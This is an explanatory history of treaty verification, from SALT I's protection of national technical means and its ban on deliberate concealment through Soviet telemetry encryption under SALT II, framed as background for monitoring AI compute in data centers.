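# Treaty protection of national technical means and bans on deliberate concealment, from SALT I to AI data centers

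## How spy satellites became a way to verify treaties

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own satellites, radars and signal receivers, which it uses from outside another state's territory to check whether that state is keeping a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union made NTM the basis for verifying nuclear arms control in 1972, when they signed the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In the agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's NTM or use deliberate concealment against them. Later US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties repeated the promises. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

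Monitoring means collecting evidence, for instance by photographing a missile field or recording a radio signal. In verification, a government uses that evidence to judge whether the other side is complying with the treaty. A government can have excellent photographs and still not know whether what they show breaks a rule.

An agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would need both. Governments would probably have to monitor AI compute, meaning the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the calculations those chips perform. Most of these chips are in data centers, which are large buildings or groups of buildings that hold thousands of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Whether promises made for missile silos would work for data centers depends a good deal on why the superpowers needed those promises.

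### The deadlock over inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about on-site inspection for more than twenty years before they limited any missiles. According to *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), the United States asked for some form of it from 1946 to 1970, and the Soviet Union usually answered that inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage. Robert Perry was an analyst at the Rand Corporation, and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, released his paper in 2025.

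Both governments had solid reasons for their positions on inspection. Washington could not tell from newspapers and embassies what the closed Soviet society was building. Moscow treated secrecy as a military asset and stood to gain little from sending its own inspectors. John Newhouse, a historian of SALT whom Perry quotes, thought the Soviet aversion to inspection was genuine, but added that the United States concealed so little that direct access would not have taught Moscow much.

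To get around the problem, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed aerial photography at the Geneva summit in July 1955. Under his proposal, called Open Skies, the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Nikita Khrushchev, then head of the Soviet Communist Party, dismissed the idea as spying, and the two countries did not adopt it.

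The dispute continued in the talks on a nuclear test ban, and the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* traces it over eight years. In October 1956 Premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower that other countries could detect any nuclear explosion, so a ban needed no international control. Eisenhower replied that only the largest tests were certain to be detected. In the summer of 1958 experts from eight countries agreed on the design of a control system, with 170 to 180 posts on land, ten on ships, aircraft flights, and on-site inspections for tremors that might be earthquakes or explosions. New data from American underground tests then showed that the methods for distinguishing earthquakes from explosions worked less well than the experts had believed.

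The two sides then haggled over how many inspections to allow. Moscow would accept at most three a year on its territory, and Washington eventually came down to seven. They also disagreed about how large an area a team could search, who could serve on it and which tremors would justify sending one. Khrushchev offered unmanned seismic stations as a substitute. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy welcomed the idea but said verification would still require "a modest number of on-site inspections", because the stations' data would leave the cause of some tremors in doubt.

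### From overflight to orbit

The United States had meanwhile been photographing the Soviet Union without permission. Its U-2 spy planes flew over the country from 1956 until May 1, 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down the one piloted by Francis Gary Powers. That August, a satellite in the American CORONA program completed the first successful photographic mission from orbit. The early satellites circled the Earth for about a day before sending their film down, and interpreters in Washington might wait several more days to see it, according to Dwayne Day's *Arms control and satellites*, a Space Review article based on declassified documents.

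Flying a spy plane over Soviet territory clearly violated Soviet airspace, but the law on satellites was unsettled. In October 1960 the Soviet writer G. Zhukov argued in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* that existing law gave no basis for considering satellite espionage lawful. He relied on Article 36 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 agreement on civil aviation, which lets a state forbid cameras in aircraft above its territory. Soviet diplomats at the United Nations pressed for a ban on space espionage.

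The Soviets gave up the effort around 1963. In December of that year they accepted General Assembly Resolution 1962, which called only for states to use space "in accordance with international law". Khrushchev had reportedly remarked in July that satellites could do the work of inspectors. Second-hand accounts differ on who heard him. Perry names the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, while an NRO memorandum names C. L. Sulzberger of the *New York Times*. The most likely reason for the change is that the Soviet Union had begun flying its own photographic satellites in 1962. The Space Review reports that American officials saw the same motive in the 1970 arms talks, noting a Soviet "desire to protect their own satellite capability".

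The memorandum that names Sulzberger, *Observation or Espionage* (1974), argues that Soviet acceptance was limited. The NRO official who wrote it granted that Moscow tolerated "observation satellites" but maintained that it had never conceded the legality of espionage from space. Resolution 1962 required respect for international law, which on Zhukov's reading forbade such espionage, so Soviet diplomats had signed nothing that bound them to leave American satellites alone. The official rejected the argument that some fourteen years of undisturbed flights had created a legal custom, and he feared that Moscow was holding back a legal case against the satellites until it was politically convenient.

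He gave too little weight to the fourteen years, during which neither side had acted against the other's satellites, but he had a point about the law. Perry reports that in 1970 Soviet negotiators insisted on a difference between permissible "national means" and "espionage", gave the U-2 flights as an example of espionage, and never explained how to distinguish the two. The American delegation chose not to question them closely about it.

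### Where the phrase came from

The term "national technical means" grew out of the Soviet position in the test-ban debate. The three-power talks in Geneva broke off in January 1962 because, according to the U.S. Department of State, Moscow claimed that "national means of detection" were adequate for every kind of test. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) took over that March. In the ENDC record, a speaker defends the claim by citing an American underground explosion in New Mexico that stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan had picked up from thousands of miles away. The West objected that recording a tremor is not the same as identifying its cause. In another session, a Western delegate complained that the Soviet Union had neither cited a scientific article nor brought a scientist to support its position.

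The two sides broke the deadlock by narrowing the ban. In July 1963 Khrushchev called for a treaty that banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where both governments agreed their existing systems could detect violations. Underground tests, the only ones that had seemed to require inspectors, stayed legal. Negotiators finished the text within ten days.

This treaty has no verification clause, and Perry is mistaken when he writes that the phrase "national technical means" entered it. Article I contains the ban, and the remaining articles cover amendment, how other states can join, duration, withdrawal and languages. Each party monitored the others with its own instruments. The United States used, among other things, its Vela satellites, which carried sensors to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. The Space Review describes them as in effect the first satellites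 used to verify a treaty.

The wording took shape later, as Washington prepared for SALT. An NRO background paper quotes the State Department's September 1968 definition of "national means of verification" as "all types of observation satellites" and other surveillance that a state carried out, alone or with allies, from outside the other side's territory and territorial waters. This was already the modern concept, but the term lacked the word "technical," which Perry attributes to the Soviets. NRO staff recalled that the longer phrase came into use by tacit agreement. It suited both governments because neither publicly admitted to having spy satellites, and it appeared in a treaty in 1972.

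### What national technical means can and cannot observe

Most of the evidence came from photographs. CORONA covered huge areas at low resolution, enough to show buildings, submarines, aircraft and tanks. A second satellite, GAMBIT, took detailed pictures of a few chosen targets, from which analysts could estimate the range of a missile or the load of a bomber. Together, they let the United States draw conclusions from what the pictures did not show. A 1968 intelligence report stated without qualification that the Soviet Union had established no new intercontinental ballistic missile complexes in the past year, because analysts were confident that CORONA would have photographed any that existed.

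That kind of confidence depends on the object being large, fixed and slow to build, and on cameras passing over everywhere it might be. Visible-light cameras record nothing through cloud or a roof, and moving objects are expensive to look for. When the NRO costed the monitoring of a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles, its worst case was six missions a year instead of four for each of GAMBIT and HEXAGON, a new wide-area satellite. The extra HEXAGON flights, meant to search built-up areas twice every six months for ABMs on vehicles, would alone have added $96 million.

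Radars on land and on ships track objects in flight and measure their path and speed. Analysts can use these measurements to calculate how strongly the air slows an object, which indicates something about its shape and weight but often too little about its purpose. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on testing missiles that release several warheads, each toward its own target. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO pointed out that American spy satellites also released several objects, their film capsules. Unlike warheads, film capsules usually slow down high in the atmosphere, but engineers can test a warhead with almost any drag or weight. Allen examined the time and place of release, drag, weight and propulsion, and found none distinctive enough for a verifiable ban.

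Radio receivers can pick up radar emissions, which reveal where the radars are and how they operate. A foreign receiver within range can also record telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight so that its designers can learn how it performed. According to a contractor's report of November 1970, photographs would give the first evidence that the Soviet Union was building more ABM sites, while signals would give better evidence that it was improving its existing ABMs.

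Signals are weak evidence because the sender controls them. Allen, by 1972 a major general, worried about an ABM disguised as an ordinary anti-aircraft missile. The Soviet Union could test it without telemetry, and the United States would have no grounds to protest because routine anti-aircraft missile tests often sent no telemetry either. Some quantities were hard to check at all. An official group that studied verification in 1969 wanted limits on throw-weight, the mass a missile can deliver after its boost stages, but did not indicate how anyone would verify them.

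The people who ran the satellites were more cautious than those who planned to rely on them. In the NRO's *Verification Papers* (1970), a staff officer complained of an "overly optimistic tone" in CIA drafts written for the White House, and reported that his office had made sure the papers on missiles became gloomier. Perry's later judgment seems fair: NTM could generally confirm limits on the number of specified weapons, and had some ability to detect significant changes in their quality. He also pointed out that a government usually has to disclose that it knows about a violation in order to stop it, and the disclosure may teach the violator how to hide better next time.

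### Satellites on the agenda

By the late 1960s the United States was ready to give up its demand for inspectors. In October 1967 Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Warnke publicly suggested relying on "our own unilateral capability" for verification, and according to Perry, the government was privately willing to do so from July 1968. Officially, it kept the demand until 1970, when Moscow refused to discuss inspection any further.

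Reliance on satellites made them a subject for bargaining, which alarmed their owners. According to the NRO background paper, the State Department wanted talks based on national means of verification, but it also wanted to keep American freedom to fly reconnaissance missions and to prevent "foreign political and physical interference" with them. The NRO's *Talking Notes for NSAM 156 Committee Working Group Meeting* (undated, last dated entry April 1970) trace how an interagency committee on satellite policy handled the problem. A draft of September 1968 proposed that non-interference with national means be "conceptually established". In May 1969 the officials who prepared the American position for SALT approved guidelines describing satellites as "the only feasible means of monitoring" a limit on strategic arms and their unimpeded operation as vital to American security. The guidelines advised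 against any confrontation over satellites. They allowed delegates to say that "national means" included "information-gathering satellites", but not to reveal how well the satellites worked.

So the delegation had to win protection for satellites it could barely describe. In May 1969, NASA proposed an openly acknowledged satellite built solely to check compliance with the treaty. Either side could cite its pictures when challenging the other. The administration rejected the idea. In talking notes, NRO staff still opposed such a satellite and asked that ratification put as little "spotlight" as possible on the secret program. Congress and the public therefore had to trust a method of verification whose main instrument the government would not acknowledge.

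The Nixon administration cancelled the HEXAGON spy satellite program in the spring of 1969 to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official, responded with papers showing that the American proposals for SALT all depended on photographs HEXAGON was supposed to take, and President Richard Nixon restored the program. When the American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki in November 1969, each side could count much of the other's arsenal from orbit, but no agreement yet stopped either government from jamming a receiver or building a roof over a missile silo. The negotiators had to settle how much of that freedom each side would give up.

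## The 1972 bans on interference and concealment, and the first disputes

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (*Treaty Between the USA and the USSR* 1972) restricted missile defenses and had no end date. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of launchers for long-range offensive missiles for five years while the two governments tried to negotiate a more complete agreement. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three paragraphs on verification, except for the name of the document.

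### Limits that satellites could count

In about 1966 American planners turned from limits on missiles to limits on launchers, because NTM could monitor launchers more easily. A satellite can see a silo but not a missile stored in a warehouse. Sidney Graybeal recalled the change at a closed hearing in September 1979, transcribed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He had worked on SALT I and then became the first American commissioner on the body that dealt with compliance.

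Under the Interim Agreement, neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972. A summary printed with the *Interim Agreement* lists 1,054 such launchers for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. About 90 of the Soviet silos were still under construction, according to a Defense Department paper attached to Connor's *SALT Compliance* (1976), a White House memorandum. The United States had 656 submarine missile tubes and could go up to 710, and the Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950, but each had to dismantle an older launcher for every tube it added. The two sides also agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent.

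The ABM Treaty allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 launchers in each. (A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one.) Test ranges could have 15 more launchers in total. The treaty also limited the number, location and power of radars. Outside the permitted sites, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar, a type that steers its beam electronically, if its average power multiplied by its antenna area exceeded three million watt-square-meters. This limit exempted radars that track objects in space or serve as NTM, so it did not ban the radars used to verify compliance.

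The Interim Agreement did not limit mobile ICBMs, which are carried on vehicles. American negotiators wanted to ban them because their numbers would be hard to verify. The Soviet side replied that neither country had any, so a freeze need not cover them. Six days before the signing, the Americans gave up the proposal and declared that they would consider the deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Graybeal repeatedly reminded the senators that such declarations did not bind the other side.

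The agreement limited launchers, so the missiles inside them could change a good deal. By early 1975 the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-19, which had about 50 percent more volume than the earlier SS-11. In 1972 the Americans had tried and failed to get an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile that would have ruled out the SS-19, so they issued their own. The SS-19 counted as heavy under that American definition, but it did not violate the agreement.

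Satellites could also detect a silo without revealing its purpose. In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union starting additional silos of a new design, which would have violated the freeze if they held ICBM launchers. The Soviets said they were launch-control centers. American analysts came to agree, but the Defense Department estimated that there might eventually be about 150 and worried that the Soviets could later convert them to launchers. The United States did not close the matter until 1977.

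### What the two governments promised

In the first of the three paragraphs, each side undertakes to use the NTM at its disposal "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". The Soviet government, which had once sought a ban on espionage from space, had now agreed that both sides "shall use" their own means of observation. The article does not list those means or mention satellites. The Soviet side is the more likely source of the wording about international law, because it fits the distinction Soviet negotiators had drawn in 1970 between permissible national means and espionage, but the statements published with the texts do not show who proposed it. At a minimum, the wording excluded flights like those of the U-2.

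In the second paragraph, each side promises not to interfere with the other's NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 1". The United States had wanted such a promise since 1968. The reference to paragraph 1 limits protection to means that are lawful and that a party is using to check the agreement. A lawyer could therefore argue that a satellite had no protection while it photographed tank divisions. In practice, the same camera photographed silos and tanks on the same orbit, and nobody on the ground could tell which pictures were for the treaty. The negotiators did not define interference or attach a penalty to it. An injured party could complain, or withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

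The third paragraph bans concealment. Each side promises "not to use deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means". This promise has three conditions. The concealment has to be deliberate, which on an ordinary reading excludes forests, clouds and factory roofs. It has to impede verification, so a party may hide a good deal as long as the other side can still do its counting. And the verification has to concern a provision of the agreement, so a party may hide anything the agreement does not limit. Neither side has to uncover anything it had already covered or help the other side's satellites.

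The paragraph ends with an exemption stating that the obligation "shall not require changes in current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Both sides had practices to protect. The Soviet Union covered the hull sections of its submarines while it built them, and Soviet delegates later pointed out that American shipyards used covers extensively too. The United States had also been putting shelters over its ICBM silos since 1962. Graybeal believed that the Soviets expected something in return for giving up any of their secrecy. The exemption looks like part of what they got, though it also suited the Pentagon.

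The exemption applies to building, assembling, converting and overhauling. It does not mention testing missiles or keeping a finished submarine in port, and the American delegation tried to use this omission. On May 20, 1972, it stressed the importance it attached to the provisions of Article V, "including in particular their application to fitting out or ...". The Americans presumably reasoned that a hull could stay in a shed for years without affecting the count, provided that a satellite could see the submarine and its missile tubes before it went on patrol. The published text lists this as a unilateral statement, with no Soviet reply, so whether fitting out a submarine was exempt "construction" remained open.

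### Why a ban on hiding is useful

The ban on deliberate concealment is useful because of its effect on governments that are not cheating. It will hardly deter a government that is prepared to cheat on missile limits.

Suppose, for illustration, that one state in ten cheats on its treaty and that cheats hide what they are doing 90 percent of the time. Honest states also hide things 50 percent of the time, to keep rain off fresh concrete, to protect a design, or out of habit. Among 1,000 such states, 90 cheats and 450 honest states would be hiding something. An analyst who saw a state hiding something, and knew nothing else about it, would raise her estimate of the chance that it was cheating only from 10 percent to 17 percent (90 in 540).

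Now suppose that a ban reduces hiding among honest states to 5 percent, while the cheats carry on as before.

| Among 1,000 states | Without a ban | With a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats that hide (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Honest states that hide (of 900) | 450 | 45 |
| Chance that a state seen hiding is a cheat | 17% | 67% |

The analyst sees what she saw before, but now she has good reason to be suspicious. Cheats could hide less, but then the other side could count what they build.

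The exemption for current practices weakens this effect. If customary covers keep the honest rate at 25 percent, concealment raises suspicion only to 29 percent. An analyst can recover some of the lost effect by looking for changes. A new cover at a site that never had one is harder to explain as current practice than a shed that has stood over a slipway for twenty years. American officials took a similar approach in the 1970s, complaining that Soviet concealment was expanding rather than objecting to all of it.

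Even at 67 percent, one accusation in three would be false. The two governments therefore needed somewhere to ask questions before they made accusations.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States proposed a forum for such questions in the second week of the talks in 1969, and the Soviet Union agreed. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty provided for the forum, and a December 1972 memorandum established it as the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC). The SCC was the first of the strategic arms treaties' consultative commissions, which are standing bodies in which the parties raise compliance questions in private. It served both SALT I agreements and first met in Geneva on May 30, 1973.

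Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever advisers it wanted. The commission met at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. The commissioners took turns presiding, and neither could rule that the other side had broken a promise. They could discuss questions of compliance, volunteer information, and work out procedures, such as those for dismantling a launcher. They could also discuss "related situations which may be considered ambiguous" and "unintended interference" with NTM. This wording allowed a government to raise a problem without accusing the other side of cheating.

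In Washington, a working group with members from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the National Security Council staff reviewed the intelligence and judged whether it indicated a compliance problem. The president then decided which questions to raise. Graybeal thought this care was necessary because a government that complained before checking its facts could embarrass itself. He also thought delay was dangerous because it might encourage the Soviets to test American resolve further.

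The commission's rules required it to meet in private and to publish nothing unless both commissioners consented. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that privacy made the exchanges fairly candid. He said the Soviets would tolerate almost any form of address in private, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to it in public. Graybeal added that the rule gave neither commissioner a veto over his own or the other government, so Washington could still publish results if it thought that was in the American interest.

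Compliance took up only a small part of the commission's time, and the Soviets made sure that roughly half of that time concerned American conduct. For example, they asked about 177 launchers for the obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles, which the United States had deactivated by the end of 1966 and had mostly sold or leased. Some had become storage for pesticides and other poisons. Graybeal did not think the Soviets were worried about these launchers. He thought they partly wanted to "keep the scorecard even".

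The commission was most useful when the two sides compared figures. In 1975 the CIA expected the Soviets to report six submarine tubes above the threshold of 740, beyond which they had to dismantle older launchers. They reported 23. American analysts rechecked and concluded that the Soviet figure was right. Early in 1976 the Soviets admitted, before the Americans could raise it, that they had not finished dismantling 41 old launchers in the required time. They agreed to send no more submarines with replacement tubes on sea trials until they had caught up. Howard Stoertz, the intelligence officer responsible for strategic affairs, thought the admission must have needed approval from the highest leaders. Graybeal judged the late dismantling to be the only clear Soviet violation in the SALT I record, though it violated the commission's procedures rather than either agreement.

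### Soviet covers and a net

The Soviet Union had been hiding parts of its strategic weapons programs since the 1960s, and during 1974 it began to hide substantially more. The State Department reviewed what followed in a July 1979 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing. American officials acknowledged that none of the new measures prevented them from verifying the agreements, but they worried about what would happen if the concealment kept expanding.

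The United States raised the subject at a special session of the SCC in early 1975 and asked the Soviet Union to stop its concealment measures. The 1979 report does not specify them, but the Defense Department paper attached to Connor's memorandum lists the three examples that the Americans gave. Soviet crews were concealing activities at missile test ranges, probably related to flight tests of a new mobile ICBM. They had also covered equipment at an ABM test range, and shipyards were covering the hull sections of ballistic missile submarines under construction.

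The Soviet side replied that none of this violated either agreement and that there was no expanding pattern. It defended the covers on submarines as past practice, and in doing so mentioned the covers in American shipyards.

The Soviets had a good textual case on two of the three examples. The Interim Agreement did not limit mobile ICBMs, so hiding a test of one did not obviously impede verification of any provision, and the exemption protected customary methods of building submarines. The cover at the ABM range was harder to defend, because the ABM Treaty limited the number of launchers at test ranges and banned the testing of mobile ABM systems. The exemption also did not apply to that cover unless the equipment beneath it was being built or converted.

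In April 1975 American analysts concluded that some of the practices had stopped and that concealment no longer seemed to be expanding. The United States closed the discussion and promised not to reopen it as long as Soviet conduct stayed consistent with the agreements. The complaint may have had an effect, since the change came within about three months. But concealment around a test program can also end because the tests end, and neither official account shows which happened here.

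The second case began in early 1977, when the United States saw a large net over an ICBM test launcher that the Soviets were converting at a test range. The Americans first raised it in the SALT II negotiations, where deliberate concealment was already under discussion. They argued that a net over a silo could impede verification of the limit on silo dimensions, and that hiding such work could reduce the confidence on which arms limits depended. The Soviets answered that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity. They had some basis for this position, because the two governments had agreed in 1972 that each could convert launchers at test ranges for testing and training. The Soviets nevertheless took the net down.

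This is better evidence for the ban than the events of 1975. The complaint concerned one identifiable object, and the Soviets removed it while insisting that they had no obligation to. However, of the eight questions the United States raised, Graybeal ranked concealment at the test range only seventh in importance to American security, and the earlier covers fifth.

### American shelters over Minuteman silos

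The longest dispute over covers was about American shelters at silos for the Minuteman, the main American ICBM. From 1962 to 1972, crews building or modernizing the silos worked under shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. Around the time of SALT I, the Air Force began strengthening the silos, which involved curing concrete and welding, and it introduced prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve silos had one at any given time. Each stayed in place for ten days to four weeks, depending on the weather.

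The Soviet Union complained through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the SCC in January 1975. It argued that the shelters hid activity from its satellites, could count as deliberate concealment, and should be removed. The United States answered that their only purpose was to protect the work from the weather. The Soviets did not accept this, and the text gave them some support, because a crew can put up a shelter to keep off snow while knowing that it also blocks a camera. The shelters were also not clearly a "current" practice. The Americans had used shelters for a decade before the agreement, but the new ones were nearly four times the size of the largest old ones, and the State Department dated their use from 1973.

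In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should use shelters over ICBM silos that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. They were still about twice as large as the biggest ones it had used before 1973. According to the July 1979 report, the Soviets protested that the smaller shelters still hindered their NTM, and the Americans replied that they had complied all along and did not need to do anything more. *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a press account of the State Department's first compliance report, incorrectly says the Soviets dropped the matter after the shelters were reduced.

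The Soviets raised the shelters again in November 1978, during the SALT II negotiations, with a more precise argument. SALT II would set a separate limit on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which included the Minuteman III but not the Minuteman II. Soviet officials objected that they had trouble telling the two missiles' silos apart and that the shelters made it harder. The United States again denied concealing anything but offered to do without the shelters, and it stopped using them in May 1979. The two sides then agreed in SALT II not to put shelters over ICBM silos if the shelters impeded verification by NTM.

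Graybeal considered this the only legitimate complaint that the Soviets brought to the SCC, and it took about six years to resolve. The general ban gave the Soviets grounds to keep raising it, but the Americans gave way fully only when the shelters threatened a limit that they themselves wanted in SALT II.

### Was the wording too loose?

Critics in Washington paid more attention to Soviet covers than to American ones. The most prominent was Melvin Laird, who had been secretary of defense when Nixon signed the agreements. In articles for *Reader's Digest*, he accused the Soviet Union of repeatedly and flagrantly violating its treaties. Graybeal replied that Laird had stretched the facts, and that he himself knew of no Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement. The Defense Department had reached nearly the same conclusion in 1976, with one debatable exception. A Soviet air-defense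 radar had seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests, but this activity stopped after the Americans complained. President Gerald Ford wrote on the department's paper that it "may answer responsible critics".

It was harder to answer the narrower criticism that nobody could demonstrate a violation because the text was perhaps too vague to violate. In each dispute over covers, the accused government could use the wording to defend itself, arguing that the covers on submarines were past practice, that the agreement did not apply to the net, or that the shelters were for the weather. The American complaint of 1975 was about a trend that might impede verification in the future, which the negotiators had not banned.

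Graybeal thought the negotiators had been "smart" not to define deliberate concealment. He argued that a precise definition would encourage the other side to design around it, whereas general language gave the United States more freedom to challenge anything that worried it. A list of what had to stay visible would also have revealed to the Soviets what American intelligence could see and what it needed. He was thinking particularly of telemetry, where a list of the important channels would have shown the Soviets which ones were worth encrypting.

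Graybeal's argument holds up if the clause was meant to let each side raise questions. The United States could ask about a net without first proving that anyone had enlarged a silo, and the net came down. The argument is weaker if the clause was meant to support a finding that someone had cheated. The Soviets had the same freedom to challenge that Graybeal valued, and they used it against the shelters. A government that meant to keep hiding something could also use the vague wording to defend itself, since the SCC had no way to decide between two readings of it.

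Officials also had trouble explaining how much they depended on Soviet good faith. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical paper from the CIA's declassified files, argues that a 1978 State Department document contradicts itself. The document says that confidence and trust are important to arms limits, but five pages later it says that the United States does not rely on trust when it assesses whether it can verify an agreement. These statements are compatible, because a government can refuse to take compliance on trust and still be less willing to sign the next treaty after seeing unexplained covers. But the document understandably did not reassure anyone who already suspected the Soviets.

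Secrecy made these disputes harder to settle in public. Senator Edmund Muskie complained at the hearing that officials kept assuring people that every question had been satisfactorily resolved, without explaining what that meant. He thought people were more likely to believe a specific charge than a general denial. In 1976, the Defense Department had conceded that restricting the facts may have fed rumors and been "somewhat self-defeating". According to Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, the SCC was particularly active under President Jimmy Carter, but the first Reagan administration, from 1981 to 1985, heavily played down its role. By then the press was full of accusations of Soviet cheating, which made it harder for the two sides to discuss anything useful in the commission.

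## Missile telemetry, encryption and SALT II, 1974–1986

SALT I limited silos and submarine tubes, which analysts could count in satellite photographs. SALT II also limited the size and weight of the missiles. Photographs do not show a missile's weight, so American analysts depended heavily on telemetry from Soviet test flights. By 1978 the Soviet Union was encrypting those signals in some tests of its largest missile.

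### A treaty about missiles

President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev settled the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which are warheads that can each be aimed at a separate target. Daniel Christman, an American army officer who wanted the Senate to approve the treaty without amendments, wrote in *The Selling of SALT* that the accord left verification unresolved, along with cruise missiles, mobile missiles and a new Soviet bomber.

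President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed *SALT II* (1979) in Vienna on June 18. It allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as a new type if it differed from the ICBMs that the two sides had flight-tested by May 1, 1979, in the number of stages or the kind of fuel in any stage (liquid or solid). It also counted if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (deliverable mass) differed from theirs by more than 5 percent.

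The two sides also agreed not to put more reentry vehicles on an existing missile than they had already tested on it. The limit for the Soviet SS-18 was ten. To stop either side from practicing the release of extra reentry vehicles without carrying them, they counted every maneuver for aiming and releasing one toward the limit, even if none was released.

Christman attributes the choice of features to what the United States could check. Only limits on a missile's size, weight, number of stages and type of fuel seemed verifiable. American NTM could not monitor the parts that make a missile accurate, such as its gyroscopes and onboard computer. By the late 1970s accuracy arguably mattered more than size, because accurate Soviet warheads could threaten American silos, but the negotiators had no good way to limit accuracy.

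Satellites also could not see how many warheads sat on a missile inside a silo. The negotiators therefore agreed on a counting rule. Once a launcher had held or launched a missile with MIRVs, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those used for tests and training. Analysts no longer had to look inside each silo, but they did have to know which missile the Soviets had tested from which kind of launcher, so the evidence for several of the treaty's main limits came from the test range.

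### How a radio signal reveals a weight

Instruments throughout a test missile measure quantities such as acceleration, fuel flow and pressure, and telemetry carries the readings to the ground.

The method uses Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. Suppose the last powered section of a missile, which aims and releases the warheads, has an engine producing 20,000 newtons of thrust. If telemetry shows this section accelerating at 5.00 meters per second squared, its mass is 20,000 divided by 5.00, or 4,000 kilograms. When it releases a warhead, its acceleration rises to 5.26, so its mass is now 20,000 divided by 5.26, or about 3,800 kilograms. Ignoring the little fuel burned in between, the warhead had a mass of about 200 kilograms.

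The analyst needs the thrust as well as the acceleration, and she can estimate it from the fuel flow. If the engine burns 8 kilograms of fuel a second and expels the gas at 2,500 meters per second, the thrust is 8 times 2,500, or 20,000 newtons. Without the thrust, she can learn from the two accelerations only that the vehicle lost about 5 percent of its mass. A 100-kilogram warhead leaving a 2,000-kilogram vehicle would produce the same readings. A tester who encrypts the fuel flow but not the acceleration therefore hides the warhead's weight, although most of the signal may still be readable.

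These numbers are invented, but they are about the right size to show why the 5 percent rule was hard to apply. If the 4,000 kilograms were the missile's entire throw-weight, a later version could deliver up to 4,200 kilograms and still count as the same type, but at 4,250 kilograms it would count as a new one. This 200-kilogram margin equals the weight of the single warhead in the example. An analyst who overestimates thrust by 5 percent will also overestimate every mass by 5 percent, which is enough to make a permitted missile look forbidden.

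American officials worried about this kind of loss. One told Clarence Robinson, who covered military technology for the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, that a missile's range, throw-weight and launch-weight would be hard to determine if encryption hid its fuel flow (Robinson 1979, *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*). Most of Robinson's sources were unnamed officials.

### Encrypted tests and lost listening posts

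Press accounts disagree about when Soviet encryption began. Kaiser's *Washington Post* report, *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (1979), says that the Soviets left their telemetry uncoded until July 1978. Robinson reports an earlier episode, which the Soviets ended after the United States raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission. The official record gives Robinson some support. The agenda in the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* lists "telemetry encryption" as an example of deliberate concealment. General George Brown, who retired as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in June 1978, attended the meeting, so senior American officials were already discussing the problem before the July test. However, an agenda item does not prove that the Soviets had encrypted anything.

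The disputed tests involved the SS-18. Kaiser's sources listed encrypted flights on July 29 and December 21, 1978, and one or more in April 1979. All carried a large single warhead that the Soviets were having difficulty with, and the coded data came from its reentry vehicle. John Lofton, a conservative journalist, said at a White House briefing that the Soviets had encoded 29 of the 31 radio channels in one recent test. Robinson gives about 50 channels for an ICBM test, while Kaiser gives more than 1,000. They were probably counting different things, since one radio channel can carry many measurements.

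The July flight came about two weeks after Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met in Geneva to negotiate over new types of missiles. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on that meeting quotes Vance calling this one of the most important unresolved issues. He offered to let each side test, but not deploy, one new ICBM before the end of 1985. Gromyko was willing to let each side deploy one as well, with or without MIRVs, if the Americans accepted Soviet positions on bombers, cruise missiles and the timing of reductions. A rule on new types would make telemetry more valuable to the Americans, but these records don't link the encryption to the talks, and the Soviets may just have wanted to hide a faulty warhead.

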